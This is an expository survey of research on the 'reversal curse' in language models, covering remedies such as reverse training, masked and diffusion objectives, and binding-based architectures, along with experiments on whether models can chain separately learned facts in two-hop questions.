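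In the last task, the prompt contains a map of several paths that start from the same point, and the model must write out the path to a given endpoint. A left-to-right model succeeded 50% of the time, no better than choosing a path at random. During training, it is always given the previous correct step and can look up the next one on the map, so only the first step requires looking ahead. The model doesn't need to recall a stored fact, because the whole map is in the prompt. Its failure therefore suggests that prediction order can also affect what a model learns to do with its context.

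### Recovering the source by search

After the training step on "A then B", the small table had information about A in column B but not in row B. Column B had a score of 0.75 in row A and zeros elsewhere, so reading down it would show that A was the most likely to have come before B. Training had stored the pairing in a cell that belongs to both a row and a column, but the model only reads along rows.

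Bayes' rule turns reading down the column into a procedure that works for any forward model:

p(*a* | *b*) = p(*a*) p(*b* | *a*) / Σ p(*a′*) p(*b* | *a′*), summing over all candidate names *a′*.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate names, all equally likely beforehand, and someone wants to know who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They put each name in turn into a forward prompt and record the probability the model gives to that title. If it is 0.5 for Uriah Hawthorne and 0.0001 for each of the other 999 names, the probability that Hawthorne is the composer is

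0.5 / (0.5 + 999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.83.

A model that gave Hawthorne's name a probability of one in 35,000 when asked directly could, in principle, identify him this way with 83% confidence. Even if his forward probability were only 0.01, he would still rank first, though with a probability of about 9%.

The information is therefore in the weights but not indexed for the reverse question. Similarly, a printed telephone directory lists the owner of every number, but finding the owner of a particular number means reading through the entries. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorized a database of soccer players, with each player's name before his statistics. If asked for players of a certain nationality or position, the model may invent an answer even though it has memorized all the data needed to answer correctly.

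The search takes 1,000 evaluations instead of one, and it gets less reliable as the list grows. With a million candidates and the same error rate of 0.0001, the wrong names would together outweigh Hawthorne by about 200 to 1. The search also needs a list of candidates. A multiple-choice question supplies one, but a model that has to generate its own is unlikely to produce an obscure name, for the same reason that it couldn't answer directly.

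In the ordinary sense of knowing, the forward model doesn't know that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, because it can't name the composer when asked. It knows this only in the weaker sense of having information that settles the question. In that sense, a wrong answer to the reverse question is poor evidence that the fact is missing. But by the same standard, anyone who can multiply knows the prime factors of every large number, because they could test the candidates one by one.

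## Repairs for the reversal curse and what the repaired models store

Next-token training on "A is B" never requires the model to predict A from B. If this is why models can't reverse facts, a training method that adds the missing prediction should fix the problem. Several such methods work, at least for invented facts. But a good score on reverse questions doesn't show whether the model stores one fact that it can use in both directions or two entries that it learned separately.

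### Training on backward text

The most direct repair is to train on each document twice, once as written and once backward. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of reversing text in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). If a sentence says that Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer, reversing the word order makes it begin "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to", while reversing it with names kept intact makes it begin "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to". Another method cuts the text into random segments and reverses their order, which doesn't require software to find the names. The model still predicts the next token, but the mother's name now comes before her son's.

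The first test used pairs of invented entities whose names were two, three or five code words long. The training text included every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse too. The task was to produce the missing reverse statements.

| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus a copy with every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
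| Plus a reversed copy with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus reversed random segments of up to three words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |

Reversing every word works badly for longer names, probably because the model learns to produce the name backward and struggles to turn it around.

Golovneva and colleagues found that recall closely follows the order of the training text, using the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li. Given all six facts about a person, a model trained with names intact recalled the full name 99.0% of the time but could give the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. A model trained on word-by-word reversal got 99.3% of the last names and none of the full names. Reversing every word makes the last name the first part of the name that the model has to predict. When names are left intact, the last name always follows the first name, and the model apparently can't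 recall it without the first name before it.

None of the models could find a name from a birth date alone. The name comes at the end of a backward biography, so the models seem to link it to all six facts together. Models trained on unvaried forward biographies had a similar problem, linking a person's employer to a combination of earlier details.

Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on facts about invented celebrities. For name-first facts, reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 89.7% when reversal kept names intact and to 99.0% when it used random segments. For description-first facts, where the reverse question asks for a description, keeping names intact raised accuracy only from 4% to 6%, but random segments raised it to 70%. Name-finding software doesn't treat a long description as a unit, but random segments of up to 25 tokens often contain most or all of one.

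The gains were much smaller on real facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters, then gave them the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the celebrity. With ten attempts per question, the model with ordinary training answered correctly 3.9% of the time, and the model with the best backward training did so 10.4% of the time, using the same amount of computation. Both scores are low, and the models are small by current standards. Backward training did little harm to other abilities. The random-segment model averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for a model with ordinary training on twice as much text.

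Other changes to the training data can help. Ma and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's reverse accuracy from near zero to 50% by adding what they call an identity bridge to the data.

### Filling in blanks

Backward text changes both the data and the direction of prediction. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM to isolate the effect of the training objective. GLM can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, and they fine-tuned it on the same name-first celebrity facts with each objective. After next-token training, the two-billion-parameter and ten-billion-parameter versions both scored 0% on reverse questions. After training on blanks, they scored 88% and 74% respectively, with forward scores similar to before.

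Lv and colleagues then adapted the method to Llama, which had been pretrained only from left to right. During fine-tuning, they hid 15% of the tokens and let the model use later words to predict the hidden ones. Llama's pretraining hadn't covered words ahead of the current position, so they treated a word three places ahead as if it were three places behind. About half the training steps were still ordinary next-token prediction, and the model ran from left to right as usual in the test. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and to 72% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

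The repair failed for description-first facts. It made the correct description more probable, but the model still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suspect that pretraining had taught Llama that one person can fit many descriptions. The success of random segments on similar facts suggests another explanation. Hiding scattered tokens leaves most of a long description visible, so the model gets little practice at producing the whole description from a name.

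The benefit also seems mostly limited to recalling facts. The method raised Llama's accuracy only from 5.3% to 6.5% on arithmetic word problems that required working backward from the answer.

### Why a blank on the left helps with a blank on the right

Masked diffusion models learn entirely by restoring hidden words. The share of words hidden in training varies at random, from almost none to almost all. To generate text, the models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. The best-known example is LLaDA, which has eight billion parameters. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) tested it without fine-tuning on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, LLaDA had to produce either the next line or the previous one.

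| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's scores in the two directions are much closer than those of the two next-token models, but mainly because it is much worse at recalling the next line. It beats Qwen at recalling the previous line by 4.4 points, or about 22 poems. The paper calls this "a large margin", which seems overstated. The models' training data also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective the way the GLM experiment did.

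It is less obvious than it seems why filling in blanks should help at all. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A when B is on the right. A reverse question such as "B is ___" puts B on the left, an arrangement absent from the training text. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains the transfer in a one-layer model. The contribution of the word B to the score for answering A is

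*α* · *Y*(A, B).

Here *Y*(A, B) measures how strongly B supports the answer A, and *α* is the attention weight from the blank to B. In the position encodings that most current models use, word order affects *α* but not *Y*. Training on "___ is B" therefore raises the same *Y*(A, B) that the model uses to complete "B is ___", provided that the blank still attends to B.

To test this, the researchers trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its matching uppercase letter, with filler symbols in the remaining places. The models then had to supply the lowercase letter when it came after the uppercase one. With sequences of ten symbols, a next-token model scored 0% and a diffusion model scored 43.1%. The diffusion model's score fell to 11.5% when position also affected *Y*, and rose to 99.8% when the position encoding only added a distance-based constant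 to the attention scores. The theory predicts this order. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA on forward statements about parents and children, the probability of the correct reverse answer also rose steadily, though it stayed below the forward probability.

This mechanism uses a separate number for each direction, so it doesn't require a single fact that works in both. Predicting A from B uses *Y*(A, B), while predicting B from A uses *Y*(B, A), which training adjusts when it hides B. In the four-item table of scores described earlier, ordinary training on "A then B" filled in row A. Training with blanks also adds an entry in row B, which works whether B comes before or after the blank.

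### Letting the model reverse its own training data

Language models can usually reverse a fact in their context, so another repair uses this ability to prepare the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) first compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting all or a large part of that dataset in the model's context. On the name-first celebrity facts, the model identified the right name from four candidates almost every time with the facts in context, but almost never after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers in training.

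Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms, arguments that derive a third statement from two others. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave better-than-chance results, perhaps because simple word associations lead to the right answer for some kinds of syllogism. Putting the statements in context worked much better.

They then had a model write out inferences from the training data and added these to the fine-tuning set. They prompted it to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. Separately, they gave it the whole dataset and prompted it to infer what followed from combining one document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the expanded data matched in-context performance on the celebrity facts and exceeded it on several other tests. It helped much less with invented categories when the data stated only which larger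 group each belonged to.

This repair leaves the training objective unchanged but still trains the model to predict in the missing direction. The prompt for single sentences included an example of a reversal, so the expanded data contained many facts in both orders. Lampinen and colleagues compare the process to learning by thinking, in which someone draws new conclusions from information they already have. The original data already contained the information, and the extra computation put it in a form that fine-tuning could use. Evans suggests that people rehearse new facts in both directions, which is much the same process.

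Fine-tuning alone sometimes enabled a model to reverse facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. One dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects under invented names, with their properties and relations. Gemini did better than chance on its reversals without any added inferences. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give a model another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has some basis for connecting eagles with birds even if it can't reverse the first statement. The celebrity facts were isolated, so tests that use them may exaggerate how badly models reverse ordinary knowledge.

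*Latent learning* (2025), another paper led by Lampinen, places the reversal curse in a wider class of failures. Its title comes from experiments on rats in mazes by Blodgett in 1929 and Tolman in 1948. The rats seemed to learn things that were irrelevant to their current goal but useful later. A language model often fails to do this, because what it learns depends on the prediction it is making at the time. The paper proposes episodic memory, a store of particular experiences, as a complement to learning in the weights. A model that could retrieve the original sentence "A is B" into its context could reverse the fact there, without having stored both directions in advance.

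### One representation for both roles

Wang and Sun argue that most repairs avoid the real problem because the repaired models still don't store the two directions as one piece of knowledge. They trace the failure to binding, which means joining information from different parts of a network into a single concept. A person who reads about the city that held the 2024 Olympics and later about the center of the French Revolution connects both to Paris. Wang and Sun suspect that a transformer doesn't connect an entity's representation as a subject with its representation as an object.

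Their other suspected cause, interference between similar names, can be written as a formula. Suppose two names activate hidden units in the patterns *α* and *β*, and the layer turns these into the vectors *a* and *b*. If the training error has gradients *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ for the two vectors, one step with learning rate *η* changes the first vector by

Δ*a* = −*η* ‖*α*‖² *g*ₐ − *η* (*α* · *β*) *g*ᵦ.

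The first term is the intended change. The second term comes from learning about the other entity, and it is zero only if the two activation patterns don't overlap. If ‖*α*‖² is 1 and the overlap *α* · *β* is 0.3, the first vector also receives 30% of the change intended for the second vector.

To test the binding explanation, Wang and Sun built a model based on Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts internal representations instead of words. Its recognition module turns a name into a vector. A second module takes the vectors for a source entity and a relation and predicts the target entity's vector. Training moves the prediction closer to the recognition module's vector for the correct entity and away from its vectors for others. The recognition module therefore builds an entity's vector whether the entity is the source or the target.

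This model learned to reverse new facts with two-token names, on which ordinary transformers had scored 0.0%. Its best mean reciprocal rank was 0.864 out of 1, but the score fell with more layers, to 0.230 in the deepest version. This fits the idea that interference builds up from layer to layer. Scores fell further when more entities shared each part of a name.

Wang and Sun reduced the interference by giving the recognition module a memory layer, which can store a nearly separate vector for each name. This improved reversal substantially, while a wider ordinary network with almost the same number of parameters helped only a little. Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer didn't help, so the layer seems to work only if the model already has consistent representations.

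The repaired model could also draw conclusions that depend on reversal. For example, a model trained on "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" has to infer "Z equals 8" from "5 plus 3 equals Z". The repaired model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718 on such problems, while ordinary transformers failed.

These results show that a consistent representation is enough for reversal in a simple artificial world. They are weaker evidence that lacking one causes the curse in large language models, because Wang and Sun told their model which parts of the text were entities. They acknowledge this, and that the memory layer relies on each entity having exactly one name. A model trained on ordinary text would have to learn that "Paris" and "the capital of France" refer to the same place. They did not examine whether the repaired model stores a fact once or twice.

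### What training has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to determine whether a repaired model stores one fact or two. They studied two repairs. One is masked language modeling, the method behind Google's 2018 model BERT, in which the model fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The other is masked fine-tuning, which comes from a 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues and works with models that read from left to right. For the fact "A > B", where > stands for the relation, the training text might be "___ > B" followed by the complete statement "A > B". Training scores only the model's predictions in the complete statement. The model has already read B when it predicts A there, so next-token training now includes predicting A from B, as the reverse question requires.

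The researchers trained small models from scratch on the simplest of several datasets, which had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. Another dataset contained comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and a third used the invented celebrities. They fine-tuned BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and Google's Gemma 3, with four billion, on these. The training data included many of the facts in both directions but the test facts only in the forward direction.

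The table shows reverse accuracy on the test facts. For the last column, the researchers still hid other parts of each statement but never the source.

| Dataset | Masked language modeling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't compare the methods fairly, because the underlying models differ on two of the datasets. The last column is more informative. It shows that these models never learned to produce a source they hadn't been trained to predict, even though they could learn from blanks and had examples of reversed facts.

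The same limitation applied in the forward direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on "A > B", sometimes hiding A or the relation but never B. The model used B to predict A, but it scored 0% when asked to complete "A > ___", even though it had effectively seen the full statement many times. The researchers call this a prediction bias. It could matter outside these experiments because developers often fine-tune chat models by training them to predict only the answers, not the questions. A model trained this way could use a fact that appears only in the questions as a cue without learning to state it.

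Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that a model can reverse a fact only if training makes it predict the source. This holds for the methods they tested but is too strong as a general rule. Wang and Sun trained ordinary transformers that could reverse facts seen only in the forward direction, as long as each entity was a single token. The sources of those facts had probably appeared as answers in other facts, but never as the answer to the reverse question in the test. Coda-Forno and colleagues' simplest dataset also used single-token entities, yet next-token training failed on it. Wang and Sun used more entities and trained for much longer, which may explain the conflicting results.

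The successful models had learned more than that A goes with B. A model that had learned only this would also answer A when given "B > ___", which reverses the relation. Having learned that femp are more dangerous than glon, it would say that glon are more dangerous than femp. The successful models never did this on the two datasets where the test made sense. The one-layer theory of diffusion models can't explain this result, because *Y*(A, B) supports the answer A whatever the relation is. The paper that presents the theory acknowledges that the theory doesn't cover how models learn which relations are inverses.

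### One fact or two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared representation by recording activity in the feed-forward layers at the point where the model had to supply the missing entity. They measured the cosine distance between the vectors for "A > ___" and "B < ___", where < is the inverse relation, and compared it with the distances to other facts. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

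Averaged over 20 facts, the forward and reverse vectors remained far apart with both repairs. In the masked language model, a fact's forward vector was about as far from its reverse vector as from an unrelated fact's vector. This suggests separate entries for the two directions, but the vectors would differ even in a model that stored a single link and used it in both directions, because the forward vector has to make the model answer B and the reverse vector has to make it answer A.

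A second test allows for this by asking whether the two vectors differ in a consistent way. Word vectors sometimes have this property, so that the step from "man" to "king" is similar to the step from "woman" to "queen". If a model reversed every fact by adding the same vector, the difference between a fact and its reverse would always be the same. Write *f*₁ for the vector of a forward fact, *r*₁ for that of its reverse, and *f*₂ for that of another fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues calculated two kinds of difference,

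Δ_rev = *f*₁ − *r*₁ and Δ₂ = *f*₁ − *f*₂,

and trained a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each component of the difference by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the difference came from a fact and its reverse. Guessing would be right half the time.

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether a probe could distinguish a fact's reversal from another fact that shared its source, its relation, or neither. With masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from unrelated facts or from facts with the same relation. With masked language modeling, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same source. The researchers found no sign of a reusable step for reversing a fact, and they conclude that the model probably stores the reverse direction as an additional entry.

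They also note that the probe detects only linear structure, so the model could reverse facts by a consistent nonlinear rule that the probe would miss. The probe could even miss some linear rules, such as swapping two numbers. Suppose a model represented each forward fact by two numbers and its reverse by the same numbers in the opposite order. A fact at (3, 1) would have its reverse at (1, 3), and the difference would be (2, −2). For a fact at (1, 4), the difference would be (−3, 3). Over many varied facts these differences would average out to about zero, as would the differences between unrelated facts. Logistic regression does no better than chance when two groups have the same average, so the probe would score about 50%.

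The two tests also give conflicting results on how the repaired models organize their facts. Masked fine-tuning groups facts with the same source more closely than masked language modeling does when measured by distance. The probe suggests the opposite, and Coda-Forno and colleagues' conclusion matches the probe result. The finer details of these measurements are therefore hard to interpret.

The training experiments are stronger evidence for two entries. If learning to predict B from A created a single fact that worked both ways, never hiding A should have reduced reverse accuracy without eliminating it. Instead, models learned each direction only when training required it, which the lookup-table account predicts and which is difficult to reconcile with a strict world model. Coda-Forno and colleagues allow that one could argue masked language modeling does produce latent learning in a model's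 behavior, since the model names A when B appears in a reverse question but not when the relation is stated the wrong way around. They regard whether separate memories underlie that ability as a debate about implementation.

Editing a repaired model could provide more direct evidence. Meng and colleagues found that changing a fact in GPT-2 XL did not change the reverse statement. A researcher could take a model that had learned both directions and change "A is B" to "A is C". If the model then answered A when asked about C, the two directions would have to share something. If it still answered A when asked about B and had no answer for C, the two directions would be separate entries in practice, however similar their vectors looked.

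## Answering questions that join two separately learned facts

A model that stores each direction of a fact separately could still combine facts by using the result of one lookup as the cue for the next. Two-hop questions test whether models can do this. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Models usually succeed when they write "John Lennon" first. When they have to answer immediately, they do well on some kinds of question and fail completely on others.

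### Two lookups in one forward pass

Suppose an eight-layer transformer reads the song title "Imagine", then "performer", then "spouse". At the "performer" position, attention brings in the title, and by layer 5 the feed-forward layers have turned the title and "performer" into a vector for John Lennon. Up to that point, the "spouse" position represents only the spouse relation. In layer 6, attention can copy the Lennon vector to the "spouse" position, and layers 6 to 8 can then look up his spouse and produce "Yoko Ono".

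The computation can't return to a lower layer. If the model stores Lennon's marriage only in layer 3, the Lennon vector appears too late to retrieve it. The model could then answer each half of the question correctly and still get the full question wrong. The model can avoid this problem by writing "John Lennon", because the name then enters the network as a token and passes through layer 3.

*Patchscopes* (2024) shows this limit in a real model, Vicuna 13B. The researchers took an internal vector carrying the result of the first step and inserted it into the model's processing of the second. This worked best at layers 6 to 16. It didn't work in late layers, and the researchers suggest that the model had already processed the second relation by then. Only 46 questions met the test's conditions, so the exact layer range is uncertain.

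### Right answers without two lookups

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model may have seen Johansson's name near "United States" so often that it gives this answer without using the year. It may also guess the United States because that phrase often follows "the country of". By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

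Yang and colleagues built a stricter test. They couldn't inspect the training text of most models, so they searched a substitute collection of 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also excluded questions that a model might answer without using the starting entity. They scored a model only on questions for which it recalled both single facts correctly, and didn't count answers that named the bridge entity.

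They tested 41 models on the remaining questions. The best models answered over 80% correctly when the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where someone was born, but only 5–6% when it was a year. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at answering immediately, but considerably better when they could write out their steps.

The 80% figure is based on only 166 questions, the ones with a country as the bridge entity. Of the 7,232 questions in the dataset, 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity. Evans's question about the Nobel Prize and Taylor Swift's birth year is of this type, which models found hardest.

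More recent models do better. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured how often models could answer questions about real facts without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. A two-hop question requires using the result of one lookup in the next once, and a three-hop question requires it twice. If each of these steps succeeded independently at the two-hop rate, Gemini would score 0.60² = 36% on three-hop questions and Opus 4 would score 0.31² ≈ 10%. The measured scores are close to these, roughly as we would expect if the models chain lookups and can fail at each step. However, memorized answers would also become rarer as the questions got longer, so the pattern doesn't rule out memorization.

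### Two invented facts

Using invented facts removes this doubt. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of linked facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question as well as the single facts, so the models could learn what such questions require. Some of the answers included the intermediate steps and some didn't. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the single facts, in separate documents and in 30 wordings each. The researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

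All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama and for Qwen 2.5 7B, Balesni and colleagues also compared the models' prediction error on the correct answers with their error after shuffling those answers among the questions. The two errors stayed nearly identical throughout training. Like the likelihood test in the celebrity experiment, this comparison showed no sign of partial learning.

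The failures don't seem to come from the facts being stored in the wrong order in the layers. If the models had scattered the facts at random, the first fact would have been in an earlier layer than the second in about half the chains, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order in Llama by updating only layers 0–12 when teaching it the first facts and only layers 12–24 when teaching it the second, but accuracy didn't improve.

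They then added a training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. Llama learned to do this only for the chains whose two-hop questions were in its training data. It had apparently learned each bridge entity individually rather than learning a general way to find one.

### One invented fact and one real one

The result changes when the second fact comes from pretraining. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked questions such as who created Nadia's favorite language or when it came out. No document outside the experiment could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the model can't have answered correctly by memorizing that link.

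Across 17 small datasets, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out any steps. Chaining could have given it at most about 65%, because it didn't know the other real facts, so it succeeded in around three out of ten cases where it knew both facts. Its prediction error was also much lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones. Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence that models can join separately learned facts. That seems right for Llama, the only model they report for this experiment, though its accuracy varied a lot between kinds of entity.

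Balesni and colleagues found the contrast surprising and left its cause open, though they ruled out differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing. They suggest that the failures come from how the model represents the bridge entity, the one that links the two facts. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an answer, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use Hay as a cue. The internal vector that makes the model say "Hay" may not be one it can use to look up Hay's birthplace.

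This could also explain the success with Scala, where the second fact and the bridge entity were both real. Scala had presumably appeared many times in pretraining, both as an answer and as a cue, which gave the model a chance to connect the two roles. A test with two invented facts about a real bridge entity would help separate these possibilities. For instance, the model could learn that Nadia's favorite language is Scala and that Scala has a certain invented mascot.

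### Facts that share a document

Llama also did better than chance at joining two invented facts when each training document contained both. This held with some irrelevant text between the facts, such as Hay's height and hobbies. When facts about ten other couples separated them, accuracy fell to chance, although the prediction error remained slightly below chance level.

A model that learns two facts from the same document may answer a question joining them with a single lookup. Suppose the document says that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Next-token training requires the model to predict "Showing" with "Russ" already in its context, so the model can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation and note that, because of the reversal curse, it works only if Showing comes after Russ in the document.

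Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found no such benefit. They mainly tested Llama 2 13B on facts about the birth years of invented people. In one task, the training data stated X's birth year and that X was born in the same year as Y, and the model had to say when Y was born. It scored 5%, the same as guessing, when the facts were in separate documents, 6% when they were next to each other, and 100% when they were in the prompt.

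The reversal curse could be responsible here, because the dataset names X first in both facts, so the model has to get from Y to X, against the order of the training data. But the model also scored only 4–6% on a task that didn't need a reversal, where Y was one year older than Z and the training data gave Z's birth year. That task is harder than the one with Russ and Hay because it involves a small calculation. Adding examples of completed inferences to the training data made no significant difference. Putting facts side by side evidently helps only under some conditions.

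### Training long past memorization

A model can learn to chain invented facts if it trains for long enough on suitable data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 20 random facts about each of 2,000 entities. They used 95% of the facts to build two-hop training examples, which join two facts. The remaining 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

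After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly but could answer at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practiced facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on those questions was close to 100%. Researchers call this late generalization grokking. On questions that joined two unpracticed facts, the model still scored zero after two million steps.

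To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues swapped internal vectors between runs on different questions and checked which swaps altered the answer. Early in training, the model seemed to link each complete question directly to its answer. By the end, it found the bridge entity in layers up to 5 and the answer in later layers, as in the John Lennon example.

They explain the change by counting entries. Let *N* be the number of practiced facts and *φ* the number of two-hop training examples per practiced fact. A model that memorizes everything needs

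*N* + *φN* = (1 + *φ*)*N*

entries. A model that chains facts needs at most 2*N*, one copy of each fact in the lower layers for the first step and another in the upper layers for the second. In the main experiment, *N* was 38,000 and *φ* was 7.2, so memorizing took about 312,000 entries and chaining no more than 76,000. Training included weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pushing weights toward zero, and this favors the solution with fewer entries.

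The model generalized sooner when *φ* was larger, and with *φ* = 18 it reached 96.7% accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data. Stronger weight decay also sped up the change. This is good evidence for the compressor account, since the model replaced a long list of answers with a rule that took less space. But adding more entities at the same *φ* made no difference. The speed of generalization depended on the proportion of space the rule saved, and the total amount saved seemed irrelevant. That weakens the argument that models fail to learn reversal because they have plenty of room to memorize, at least for models that train this long.

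The same count may explain why Llama and GPT-4o didn't learn to chain. Each of the 450 complete chains had two single facts and one combined answer, so memorizing meant storing three items, while chaining would have required only two. The models also went through the data only once, although in 30 wordings. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio of combined answers to single facts may have been too low, but add that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a higher one.

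Grokking is not a reliable sign that a model has learned to chain facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a model can grok without using the two-step mechanism and can acquire the mechanism without grokking.

### Where the second fact has to be

The model could perfectly recall facts it had not practiced combining, but it failed on questions that joined them. Wang and colleagues propose that training never required those facts in the upper layers, so the model kept no copies of them there. On this account, it could still find the bridge entity, but the second lookup had nothing to retrieve.

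This predicts that a model should be able to use an unpracticed fact as the first step but not as the second. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the two positions separately in a similar setup.

| First fact | Second fact | New two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Learned after memorization |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | Learned later still |
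| Practiced | Unpracticed | Never learned |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Never learned |

In a further test, Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second position in all the training examples. The model could still use those facts first, but it failed on questions that needed them second. Its success with unpracticed facts in the first position also depended on how many other facts were practiced. It succeeded when 80% of the facts were practiced, but not when 50% or 30% were.

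After training on "Hay was born in Showing", a model can retrieve the fact when it reads the word "Hay", but not when a vector for Hay first appears halfway up the network. The reversal curse is similar, because a reverse question gives the model a cue that identifies a fact it has stored, but the model can't retrieve the fact from that form of the cue. Wang and Sun, who also worked on the grokking experiments, proposed a similar mismatch in their binding explanation of the reversal curse.

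A model can get around the two-hop failure more easily than the reversal failure. In a two-hop question, it can write down the bridge entity, which then serves as the cue for recalling the second fact. This doesn't work for a reverse question, because the missing cue is the answer itself.

Ye and colleagues also found that a model can represent the bridge entity clearly before it can use it to answer new two-hop questions. Early in training, when the model still failed on these questions, they could already decode the bridge entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases involving practiced facts. Later, the vectors for the same bridge entity became more alike across questions, so the upper layers could respond to them in the same way. To confirm this, the researchers moved such a vector from one question into another. The model often gave the answer that fitted the first question's bridge entity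 and the second question's final relation, so the vector could be reused across questions.

A probe can find information in a model's vectors even when later layers can't use it, so Llama 2 may not be able to use the maps that Gurnee and Tegmark extracted from it.

### Several copies of one fact

Ordinary pretrained models are less restricted than these small ones. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on facts that linked an invented person to a real city. The model could use these facts as either the first or the second step in answering a question. In the first-step dataset, it learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and was asked what language people speak in his city. In the second-step dataset, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and was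 asked to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so training couldn't change them. They ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded the position of the correct one, counting from zero. For a model with no knowledge of the invented facts, the average position was about 9.

| Frozen layers | Invented fact as first step | Invented fact as second step |
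|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the invented facts perfectly unless all its layers were frozen. So fine-tuning had stored each fact in both the lower and the upper layers, and each copy supported a different kind of inference. This is compatible with a lookup table in which a single fact has several entries. An editing method such as ROME, which changes one place in the network, can therefore leave other copies of the fact unchanged.

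The table also raises a doubt about the attempt to force Llama's facts into the right order. Balesni and colleagues put the second facts in layers 12–24, whereas OLMo used its last eight layers for the second step. The models are different, but both have 32 layers, so Llama's second facts may have been in layers too early for the second step, even though the order was right.

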